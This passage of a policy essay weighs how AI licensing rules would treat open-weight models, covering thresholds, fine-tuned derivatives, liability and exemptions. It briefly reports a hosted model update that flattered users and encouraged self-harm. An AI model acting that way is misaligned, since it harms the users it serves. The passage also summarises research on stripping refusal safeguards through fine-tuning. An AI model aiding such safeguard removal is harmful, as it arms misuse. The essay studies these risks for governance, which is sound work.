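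Compute is a poor guide to ability across these models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about four times as many operations as training V4-Pro, yet V4-Pro is far more capable. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro only three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the obsolete Llama model but might miss V4-Pro. The mismatch between compute and ability grew in September 2026, when *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a base model that performs as well as V4-Pro's while using at most 16 billion weights per token. DeepSeek partly credits better training data. If the new model trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it took about a third of the compute.

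A fixed threshold also reaches more developers every year, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them. xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 operations in February 2025. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, up from about 30 in April 2025. Many of those models will be unremarkable by then, yet the rule will cover them and miss capable models trained with less compute.

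Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. In 2023, a commenter on an online forum calculated that if training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today and algorithms get twice as efficient each year, 10^24 operations will be enough in ten years. At a tenfold improvement each year, Epoch AI's best guess for 2026, that would take three years. A threshold lowered to match would soon apply to university laboratories. Some drafters prefer "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms, but its accuracy depends on estimates of algorithmic progress, which vary widely.

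Drafters also disagree on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements and finds thresholds for licensing or monitoring that range from 10^22 to 10^25 operations. The strictest proposal would also prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a limit that every model in the table exceeds.

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of training operations misses. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes four: extensive fine-tuning, reusing another model's knowledge through distillation and similar methods, enlarging an already trained model, and giving the finished model more computing time for each answer. Open weights make the first three easier, since anyone can start with a strong model. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani predicted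 that a burdensome rule would create a class of models just below the threshold. V4-Pro nearly fits that description, but DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to save compute anyway.

Compute remains useful for deciding which models officials should look at. It's much less suitable for deciding which models the public may have.

### Measured capability

A law could instead test for dangerous abilities directly. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by the abilities relevant to the risks, and update the definition as the technology advances. An efficient open model and an inefficient closed one would then be treated the same if they had the same abilities.

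A capability test works for a license to release a model, but a license to train one would be needed before there is a model to test. Officials would have to trust the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities or be ready to stop the training run partway through. Stopping late is expensive, and a small developer might not survive the loss.

Whether a model needs a license can also depend on who writes the test. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 36 tasks that each required a complete working exploit, a program that breaks into a system through a software flaw. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that K3 solved 14, while GLM-5.2 solved 8. In a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, K3 had 41 chances to run code of its own choosing on a target system and failed every time. If the law required a license for any model that can write working exploits, K3 would need one based on Moonshot's tests but not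 based on the government assessment. Harder tests aren't necessarily wrong, but developers need to know in advance which tests count.

Public benchmarks are cheaper and more predictable, but they measure general ability better than danger and go out of date quickly. Specialized tests for hacking or biology need experts that a university group may not have. If the government ran these tests free of charge, a capability test would probably treat open developers more fairly than a compute threshold does. The best open models would still need a license, since they have the abilities being tested for.

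### Training cost and company size

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It wasn't a licensing bill, but a licensing law could use the same two tests. The thresholds imply a price of about $1 per 10^18 operations. If computing gets twice as cheap, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and falls outside the rule. The cost test therefore keeps the rule from spreading to smaller firms as prices fall, but it also exempts more powerful models each year. At the bill's implied price, V4-Pro's main training run would have cost about $10 million and Kimi K2's about $3 million.

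A cost test also needs accounting rules. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of spending on research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.AI (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A developer that reports only its final run can therefore look much smaller than one that includes its experiments. A university may also pay little or nothing for time on a public supercomputer, so the law would have to assign a market price to that time or it would unintentionally exempt some very large projects.

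*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. A company's size is easier to establish than a model's abilities, and it doesn't change when someone invents a better training method. Nearly all volunteers, universities and startups would be exempt without having to prove anything about their models. A commenter in the 2023 forum discussion suggested a cutoff of $100 million a year in spending on AI computing, which would have caught all the big laboratories of the time. OpenAI, for example, had spent more than $400 million in 2022.

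A test based on a developer's size misses some of the most important developers of open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A cutoff set with Anthropic in mind could easily exempt Z.AI, whose open models have been among the best at hacking. A test based on revenue would be even worse, because a developer that gives its models away may earn little from them.

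A test based on the developer's size also covers models that nobody is worried about. If Amazon needed a license for every model it released, it would need one even for small open models that a startup could publish freely. A law can prevent this by requiring a license only when the developer is large and the model is powerful, but each added condition gives developers another way to avoid needing a license.

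### Who should hold the license

A company that trains a model, runs it and sells access can apply for any licenses the law requires. If it rents its computers, their owner may need a license too, as in Smith's example of Microsoft and OpenAI. Open development divides the same work among people who may never have met, and each of them might need a license.

The group that trains the model knows the most about it and can still decide not to publish. The computing provider is easier to find and can check a customer's identity, but it may know nothing about the model except the size of the training job. A website that hosts weights could refuse unlicensed files. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, according to a company report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, so it would need an automatic way to recognize the few that the law covers. Even then, users could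 share the files elsewhere.

Choosing who should hold a license can be awkward when a model's developers are volunteers. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, and in 2022 it published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights. A cloud company, CoreWeave, supplied the computers. If licenses had been required, CoreWeave could have held one for the data center, but EleutherAI had no company behind it to apply for the training license. Someone would have had to promise that the group would protect the weights, report incidents and pay any fines, and a volunteer would have been unwise to promise that on behalf of strangers in other countries.

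Developers can solve part of the problem by forming a legal organization, as EleutherAI did in 2023 when it set up a nonprofit. Universities are already legal organizations, but it can be unclear who is responsible for their joint projects. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Under a licensing law, the members could choose one institution to apply for all of them. That institution would then be responsible for work done at the others, and perhaps for whatever the public did with the weights. Its lawyers might well advise against applying, even if the project was below any sensible threshold for danger.

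EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and others argued in a paper on the draft EU AI Act that duties should fall on the people who use models downstream. This approach suits many everyday harms, such as discrimination by an employer that screens job applicants with an open model. It does little to stop criminals, but licensing everyone who downloads a model wouldn't stop them either.

### Models made from other models

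Fine-tuning is the hardest case when deciding who and what needs a license. After a developer publishes a licensed model, thousands of people may produce altered versions, called derivative models. Most make changes that would matter little to a regulator, such as adapting the model to a language or a company's documents, but some remove the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

Requiring a separate license for every derivative would more or less stop open development. In 2023, a search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face found 3,276 models within weeks of Meta's release. A regulator that spent one working day on each would have needed about 15 people for a year to review the descendants of a single model family. Developers would have had to wait for these reviews, although much of the value of open weights lies in quick, cheap experiments. A commenter predicted that large companies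 would treat fines as a business expense, while independent developers would stop work and wait for permission.

If derivatives don't need a license, a developer can get approval for a safer model and let others publish a dangerous version of it. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out the same gap in Biden's order, whose reporting rule didn't cover cheaply fine-tuned versions of open models.

The obvious compromise is to set a threshold for the extra training. In its final form, SB 1047 applied to fine-tuning of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That is about three times the compute DeepSeek used for V4-Pro's entire main training run, so very few derivatives would qualify. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit further training above 10^23 operations, but even that limit is much too high to catch cheap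 changes. At the price of compute implied by SB 1047, the $600 that the Stanford researchers spent on their version of LLaMA would have bought at most 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundredth of the limit.

Regulators can therefore use compute to identify projects that add a lot of training to an open model, but not the ones that strip out its safeguards. A law could require a new license for large amounts of further training and leave small changes alone, on the assumption that somebody will remove the safeguards from any open model. The regulator would then have to take that removal into account when it judged the original model. Hobbyists would be free to work, but the original developer would find it harder to get a license, because a promise that the model refuses harmful requests would count for little.

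### Fixed costs

Some licensing costs, such as those of filling in the application, hiring testers, securing the computers and keeping records, are the same for small and large projects. If these came to $1 million per model, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run. They would add a third to the cost of a run of Kimi K2's size, which is about $3 million at the price used above. A fine-tuning project with a budget of $600 could not afford them.

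Proposals rarely specify these costs. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published model legislation that provided for application fees but named no amounts. It exempted research and open-source projects from the fees and promised support for small businesses. In *RTFB*, a long commentary on the draft, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous.

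Fees are probably the smallest part of the burden. The draft also allowed the regulator to demand outside audits, attempts by experts to break into the developer's systems, and insurance. Officials would consider an applicant's resources and reputation in deciding whether to grant a permit. Mowshowitz worried that this could lock out newcomers and anyone the government disliked. An open project with few assets and no track record would start at a disadvantage even if applying were free. The Center's 2025 version, *Model Legislation*, based permits on independent private audits, which might be quicker than a government review but leaves open who pays the auditor.

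### The Center for AI Policy's attempt to limit overreach

The Center's first definition of frontier AI, in 2023, was much broader. It covered any model that met at least one of several criteria, such as scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, or being trained on more than a trillion tokens. The Center said its plan would leave the vast majority of AI developers alone.

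Readers of the announcement *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring* immediately objected that Llama, Falcon, MPT and other open models had trained on a trillion tokens or more. They also pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%, and one reader called these models "laughably far from threats". Existing image generators were also not far below the token limit.

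Thomas Larsen, then the Center's executive director, dropped the token criterion but defended the general approach. He said the definition covered the models over which the agency would have authority, and the agency would restrict only some of them. The definition had to include some harmless models, he argued, because developers can't predict a model's abilities exactly. He had put the benchmark line just above Llama 2, which scored 68.9%, because regulating anything weaker seemed pointless when anyone could use Llama 2 instead.

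The Center for AI Policy proposed three changes to limit the harm from the broad definition. It would exempt existing open models and add a fast track for models that met the definition but were clearly harmless. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) gave demand forecasting and fraud detection as examples. Later, a tiered system would require developers of less powerful models only to file reports.

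By April 2024 the tiers were in the draft law:

- Models trained with less than 10^24 operations would at first count as low concern and face no restrictions.
- Above that, a medium-concern developer would register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, training would have to stop until the developer had the right permits.
- High-concern models, which had a dangerous ability or were at or very near the frontier, would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment.
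- Extremely high-concern models would face further precautions.

The fast-track form would be less than two pages long, and existing systems would keep their exemption.

This was an improvement on the first plan. Most hobby projects would fall into the lowest tier, and medium-concern developers would register instead of waiting for permission. Mowshowitz, who supports regulation of advanced AI, still thought 10^24 was too low. Every open model in the table above exceeds it, including the small V4-Flash. Mowshowitz also doubted that a model's purpose justified a fast track, since a system with a harmless purpose may have other abilities.

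The changes did much less for general-purpose open models near the frontier. The fast track was for models with a narrow purpose, so it wouldn't help them, and their abilities would put them in the high-concern tier. Anyone who downloaded one would need a permit to possess the weights. A deployment permit would apply to a specific set of users, whereas an open release is for everyone. Larsen had frankly written in 2023 that the aim was to "avoid pushing the frontier of open source AI". The Center never intended its safeguards against overreach, which protected ordinary developers, to cover the strongest open models.

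## Checking whether an open release can meet the license conditions

The Center for AI Policy's draft includes permits for people who download models, but most licensing proposals don't go that far. They set conditions such as security, testing and monitoring, which at first seem to treat open and closed models alike. Narayanan and colleagues, however, called both licensing and liability "inimical to openness" in 2023. They gave two examples of duties that nobody can fulfill after publishing a model's weights: preventing particular uses of the model and watermarking everything it produces. Other conditions are less clear-cut, so the claim has to be checked against each one.

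The table compares a company that keeps its weights on its own servers with one that has published them.

| Condition | Weights kept on the developer's servers | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights secure | The developer limits access and guards against theft | Not possible after release |
| Test before release | The developer tests the model together with its filters | Fully possible, but the developer should also test altered versions |
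| Build in lasting safeguards | The developer trains the model to refuse and adds filters that users can't reach | Partly possible; users can remove the filters at once and the training with some effort |
| Screen users | The developer checks identities and bans customers | Not possible for downloads |
| Monitor use | The developer can read requests and answers | Not possible, apart from indirect signs |
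| Mark generated content | The developer adds a mark before the output leaves its servers | Partly possible; users can remove the mark |
| Report incidents | The developer searches its own records and listens to outsiders | Partly possible; the developer depends on outsiders |
| Correct faults | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | Partly possible; users may ignore the new version |
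| Withdraw the model if the license is revoked | The developer shuts off access | Not possible |

An open developer may also sell access through an API, as Z.AI does, and can screen and monitor those customers as a closed company can. But a customer it bans can download the model instead.

### Secrecy, screening, monitoring and recall

An open release cannot meet a condition to keep the weights secret or screen every user, because it lets anyone download the weights. A developer can ask people to register first, but this screens only those who register, and others can get leaked copies, as happened with the original LLaMA.

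Tse and colleagues suggest that websites such as Hugging Face take over some of the identity checks and monitoring. They concede this has limits, partly because the original restrictions on use often disappear when somebody alters and re-uploads a model.

Many models have no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 came with an acceptable use policy. About 61% had permissive copyright licenses such as Apache 2.0, which allow few limits on how people use a model. American courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that users never clearly accepted, and a developer usually has no way to find out that someone has broken them. For example, Meta's terms ruled out military use, but *Beyond the Binary*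 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Developers can't monitor a downloaded model because it runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing back to them. Tse and colleagues list some substitutes, such as looking for patterns of abuse on similar closed systems and watching altered versions that people share publicly. A developer might learn from these that criminals have started to use models for a certain kind of fraud, but couldn't identify who is running a private copy or shut it down.

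Open-weight and hosted releases differ most in whether the developer can recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use the two cases to show that OpenAI could reverse the first release but not the second. If a regulator revoked a license for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could take down its own copy and ask Hugging Face to do the same. New users would then have more trouble finding the model, but every existing copy would still work. The regulator could fine OpenAI, but only for continued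 use that OpenAI could no longer stop.

Researchers are working on two technologies that may eventually offer a way around this. One is models that run only on particular secure hardware, and the other is encryption that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights. Neither is close to practical for frontier models. The encryption methods that Casper and colleagues reviewed could handle tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues also don't count such releases as open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. If the developer could switch off every copy, users would have something closer to a rented model. Monitoring and recall therefore conflict with open release almost as directly as secrecy does, and better engineering is unlikely to change that.

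### Testing, marking, reporting and repair

An open developer can run any test that a closed developer can, provided it does so before publication, but it has more to test. A closed company can test its product as customers will use it, with the filters on, while an open developer has to consider how strangers could modify the model. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open models contained nothing about deliberate tampering, and gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported tampering tests before release.

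The extra testing takes money and skilled staff, which is hard on small projects, but it is compatible with openness. Even the AI Frontiers commentator, who opposes most restrictions on open models, would accept a duty to get an outside evaluation and share the findings with CAISI "if necessary". Openness also helps with testing in the longer run, since any researcher can keep examining a published model without the developer's permission, but their findings come too late to affect the decision to publish.

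Some developers postpone that decision. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners test the model in a controlled setting, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also favors releasing models in stages, so that people who defend computer systems have time to prepare. In the early stages, the developer can meet every condition in the table just as a closed company would, but it loses control of the model once it publishes the weights.

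Whether an open release can meet a duty to mark content depends on how the duty is worded. A closed developer can attach a hidden signal or a label to each output. An open developer can release software that does this by default, but users can turn it off. It can also train the model to mark its output, which is harder to undo, though further fine-tuning or direct changes to the weights may still remove the mark. An open developer can therefore easily meet a duty to supply a marking tool, but ensuring that all of a model's output carries a mark is impossible, as Narayanan and colleagues said. Such a requirement would also do little to stop the people who cause most concern, since anyone planning a disinformation campaign has a good reason to remove the mark.

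Open developers can report incidents too, and the code of practice for the EU AI Act already calls for providers of the most powerful open models to track and report serious ones. Incidents are harder for open developers to discover, because they can't search logs after a suspicious event as a closed company can. They depend on journalists, researchers, the police and companies that use their models. They can publish a contact address and quickly pass on what they hear. Regulators should interpret the resulting numbers carefully, because an open model with few reported incidents may be safe or may have had incidents that its developer never heard about.

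Repairing an open model works about as well as repairing ordinary software that doesn't update itself. If the model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer can publish a corrected version, and a hospital that uses the model will probably install it. But users don't have to install it, and someone who likes the old version because it helps with hacking will keep it. Repairs therefore deal with accidents much better than with deliberate misuse.

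### Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

After a model's weights are published, the only safeguards that stay with every copy are those the developer built into the weights. A licensing board would want to know how long these safeguards last when someone tries to remove them. Researchers usually measure this in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights.

Most safeguards of this kind teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the evidence on them is discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and looked for the most harmful result that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer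 to 1 for a specific and convincing one. Tampering could push every model's rating above 0.74. Among the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the highest ratings were between 0.86 and 0.90.

The hardened models did little better. The most resistant one lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its knowledge score before any tampering was only about 18%, against 45% for the original model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its business, weakened the refusals somewhat. Nearly all the models were small, but shorter tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave no sign that size helps.

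Researchers who invent a defense often report that it withstands thousands of steps or more. When other people attacked the same defenses, the best result Casper and colleagues found was several hundred steps. A license applicant's own figures would therefore need independent checking.

An alternative is to keep the model from learning dangerous facts, so that fine-tuning has nothing to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, working with EleutherAI and the British AISI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data from which an automatic filter had removed texts related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The researchers then tried to teach the finished models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300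 million tokens of scientific text.

The filtered models resisted throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues reported that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not weaken the models on unrelated subjects. This looked promising for license applicants because filtering took little computing and a developer can finish it before release.

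O'Brien and colleagues cautioned that their models were weak by the standards of the time and that they used multiple-choice questions about related biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The 10,000-step attack was also small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips. They thought the main obstacle for an attacker might be getting good training material, since experts had spent more than $200,000 preparing the harmless test questions and texts. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and none of the defenses in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

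OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text in several biology-related datasets used to train the model, but the model was still about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. *Deep Ignorance* used a stricter filter, so the two findings are compatible, but the gpt-oss result shows that partly reducing the data may achieve nothing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international survey of the field, still cited the tenfold advantage that summer. In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, depending on the mathematical form they used to write the same weights. They also proved that knowing a model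 contains no information about a subject isn't enough to guarantee that it will learn the subject slowly. Their runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, with three repetitions each, so they don't show what would have happened over 10,000 steps. Still, the results make it hard to defend a license that relies on filtering alone.

Filtering is also poorly suited to hacking, the area where open models have made the most worrying progress, because attacking a computer system and defending one require much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. A model that knew nothing about breaking into networks might be safer to publish, but it would be of little use to the defenders whom open models are supposed to help.

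### Testing the model as if the safeguards had failed

For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the model would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. First they trained the model until it refused almost nothing, which did not reduce its general ability. Then they made it as good as they could at biology and at hacking.

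In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's internal danger level "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below this level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model was one point better than o3 on one test and worse on the rest. In tests by an outside group, SecureBio, the two were about equal. The altered model was worse than o3 at hacking, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group agreed that the altered model did not reach "High".

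Wallace and colleagues also measured marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what is already available. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already did about as well as the gpt-oss model that OpenAI planned to release. They hadn't given those other models the same harmful training, so if anything the comparison overstated the risk gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a real attacker might have had better data or tools.

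This kind of test suits a licensing system because an open developer can pass it honestly, without promising that safeguards will last or that it will know who uses the model. The developer has to show that the model would be tolerable even if the worst actors used it. The result can go out of date quickly, as GLM-5.2's progress at hacking showed. Wallace and colleagues anticipated something like this, writing that even small open models might one day reach "High". They also warned against looking only at marginal risk. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a regulator could approve every one and end up with a very dangerous model publicly available.

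Tests of this kind measure what an altered model can do, but not how often people will misuse it or how well safeguards hold up outside a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effect of protections for open models among the key gaps in the evidence. A regulator that required proof of lasting safeguards would currently have to refuse every capable open model, but one that accepted worst-case tests could approve those whose capabilities remained low enough in the tests.

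### Liability as a near-equivalent of a ban

Liability looks gentler than licensing, since nobody has to ask permission. Narayanan and colleagues argued that liability would amount to a ban on publishing weights if it were serious enough. A rough calculation shows why. A developer's expected bill is

expected liability = downloads × chance of serious harm per download × damages per case

Suppose people download a model three million times a month, as they did gpt-oss-120b, and one download in ten million leads to serious harm costing $100 million. The rate and cost of harm are invented, but with them the developer's expected liability would be $30 million a month, or $10 per download. A closed company with as many customers could add $10 to its price, watch for suspicious behavior and close accounts. An open developer's liability would also grow with downloads, but it usually earns nothing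 from them and can't do anything about a user who turns out to be dangerous.

Much depends on the legal standard. A developer liable only for carelessness could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model properly and published the results, which would make open release harder but still possible. According to AI Frontiers, developers can't count on this defense yet, because legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what reasonable care requires, and the customs they can look to come mostly from closed companies. A judge who took closed practice as the norm might regard publishing the weights as careless in itself.

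Liability would also affect open developers unevenly. Amazon has a lot to lose and would probably be cautious. A group of volunteers with no assets could ignore the threat of a lawsuit, since a victim would have nothing to collect, and a developer in another country might be hard to sue. So the law might discourage the companies best able to test their models while having little effect on others.

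Narayanan and colleagues think it much more justifiable to place liability on products that use AI than on the underlying models. A company that builds a medical service on an open model can test, monitor and insure that service. Placing liability there would preserve open release, but like the downstream duties EleutherAI and others proposed, it would do little about criminals.

### What a regulator has to fear

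Even if a law allows for open models, the officials who decide each application have reasons to be stricter than it requires. If an agency approves an open model and a terrorist uses it, there will be hearings, and everyone will know which agency approved it. If the agency refuses a harmless model, the losses are spread among people who may never learn of them, such as a doctor who would have adapted it to a local language or a student who would have found a flaw in it. The FDA, Marcus's preferred example, faces the same problem, because patients injured by an approved drug can name it, while those a rejected drug would have cured usually don't know it existed.

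An example with invented numbers shows how this affects open models in particular. Suppose releasing a model would bring society 1 unit of benefit and carry a 1% chance of a disaster that does 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.5, so release is worthwhile. But if the agency gets all the blame for a disaster and credit for only a tenth of the benefits, approval brings it 0.1 in credit and 0.5 in expected blame, so it refuses.

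Now suppose the developer keeps the same model on its own servers, and the agency can order a shutdown early enough to prevent 90% of the damage. The expected damage drops to 0.05, and the agency approves the application. It treats the two applications differently only because it can correct a mistaken approval of the hosted model but not of the open release.

An agency would also face pressure to approve applications. A large company will complain loudly about a refusal, and politicians will ask why Americans can download a Chinese model that is just as good. An agency that has grown too close to the industry may approve too much. Congress has never created an AI licensing agency, so there is no record of refusals, and the argument about blame remains a prediction. It seems more likely to hold for a university or a volunteer project, whose rejection might not make the news, than for a company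 like Amazon.

The AI Frontiers commentator would counteract this caution by putting the burden of proof on the government. Open release would be legal by default, and the government could restrict a model only if it had good evidence of an unacceptable risk that it couldn't reduce in a less burdensome way.

### The view that open release is the problem

Supporters of strict conditions can accept nearly everything in the table and still conclude that the law isn't biased against open models. They argue that the law requires every developer to be able to stop a dangerous model, and that an open developer has chosen a form of release that makes this impossible. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, write that open models come with "no undo button", and want developers to publish weights only when credible evidence shows they can control the risks.

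Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that people have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but argued that waiting for it would be a mistake because the weights would be everywhere by then. Critics such as the AI Frontiers commentator reply that the same reasoning could justify restricting almost any new technology based on speculation.

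Warnings about the hazard are harder to dismiss because they don't come only from closed companies, which gain from restrictions on their competitors. Tse and colleagues, in a framework that Z.AI helped to write, advise treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Thinking Machines, which calls safe open models public goods, also says that the risks of misuse are real and that release is irreversible.

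The agency example partly supports this view. With those numbers, society gains 0.5 from open release and 0.95 from closed release of the same model. An official who cared only about the public, and not about blame, would still prefer closed release unless openness brought additional benefits worth more than 0.45. Research by outsiders, privacy, lower prices and competition might well be worth that much for an ordinary model, but they are less likely to be for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

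If Özcan and colleagues are right, a general exemption for open models would be a serious mistake, because it would remove the checks from the releases that nobody can correct. But their argument doesn't justify every condition for every model. A model that stays harmless after the worst alterations anyone can devise doesn't need secrecy, user screening, or a recall plan. If a model fails such a test, the law would be working as intended when it refuses a license.

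The comparison also has to account for the weaknesses of closed models. Users trick them into answering questions they are meant to refuse, thieves may steal the models' weights, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell.

A law that requires every licensed model to be recallable bans the open release of all the models it covers, including harmless ones, even if it never mentions open release. If legislators want such a ban for models with certain abilities, it would be more honest to say so and defend it.

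## Drafting a license rule that leaves room for open models

Legislators can write a licensing law that doesn't ban open release. They can exempt some or all open models, judge open releases by a separate test, drop the conditions that nobody can meet after publication, or regulate something other than the model. Each approach means giving up some control in return for openness. Governments have tried or drafted most of them, though usually in laws milder than licensing.

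### Exempting all published weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the simplest exemption in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff calls the rule the first export control on AI models. Companies could develop and release models at home without permission, but they would have needed a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. According to the National Law Review, BIS would normally have approved exports to a list of close allies and refused them elsewhere. The control began at 10^26 training operations, which a critic on the forum LessWrong put at about twice the compute of the most advanced models of the time.

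Open weights needed no license. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology that its owner has published for everyone generally falls outside the regulations, so an exporter has no duties under them for it. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions for foreign data centers also exempted any "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

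An American company would have needed a license to send a covered model's weights to a single firm in India, and could have expected a refusal. Oddly, it could have published the same weights for the whole world, including China, without a license.

BIS based the exemption on a July 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. NTIA didn't recommend restrictions at that point. It wanted the government to collect evidence on what open models could do, compare it with set thresholds, and change policy if a threshold was crossed. The BIS rule's threshold for closed models would have risen with the most advanced open model, ArentFox Schiff explain, since there is little point in restricting weights that are no better than those anyone can download. A foreign developer could therefore have loosened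 American controls by releasing a stronger open model.

The exemption also covered most derivative models, although a company that trained an open model much further could still have needed a license. These provisions were never really tested, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to formally withdraw and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

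The US government faced a similar dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required programmers to get a license to send it abroad or post it online. In 2000, after lawsuits and complaints from industry, officials let people publish encryption source code without a license if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. Since 2021, most publishers haven't had to send that email. The compromise worked because strong encryption was already available in other countries and protected far more people than it endangered. The same reasoning supports an exemption for open weights when equally capable weights are already public, but not when a model has a new and dangerous ability.

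A blanket exemption for open models fits even less well in a law that licenses development. A developer applies for a training license before the model exists, so to qualify for the exemption it would have to promise to publish the weights later, and it might change its mind. If the law licensed only releases, a company that failed to get a license for a chatbot could use the exemption to publish the weights instead, which is the one kind of release that nobody can undo.

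### Exempting open models below a risk level

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require licenses, but it shows how a narrower exemption works. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those who publish the weights under a free and open-source copyright license can skip this, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. They also lose it if they make money from the model (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*).

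DeepSeek's V4-Pro is almost exactly at that threshold, according to the compute estimates given earlier. The AI Frontiers commentator calls this kind of threshold a "regulatory cliff", because an open developer's legal position changes suddenly when its models get good enough.

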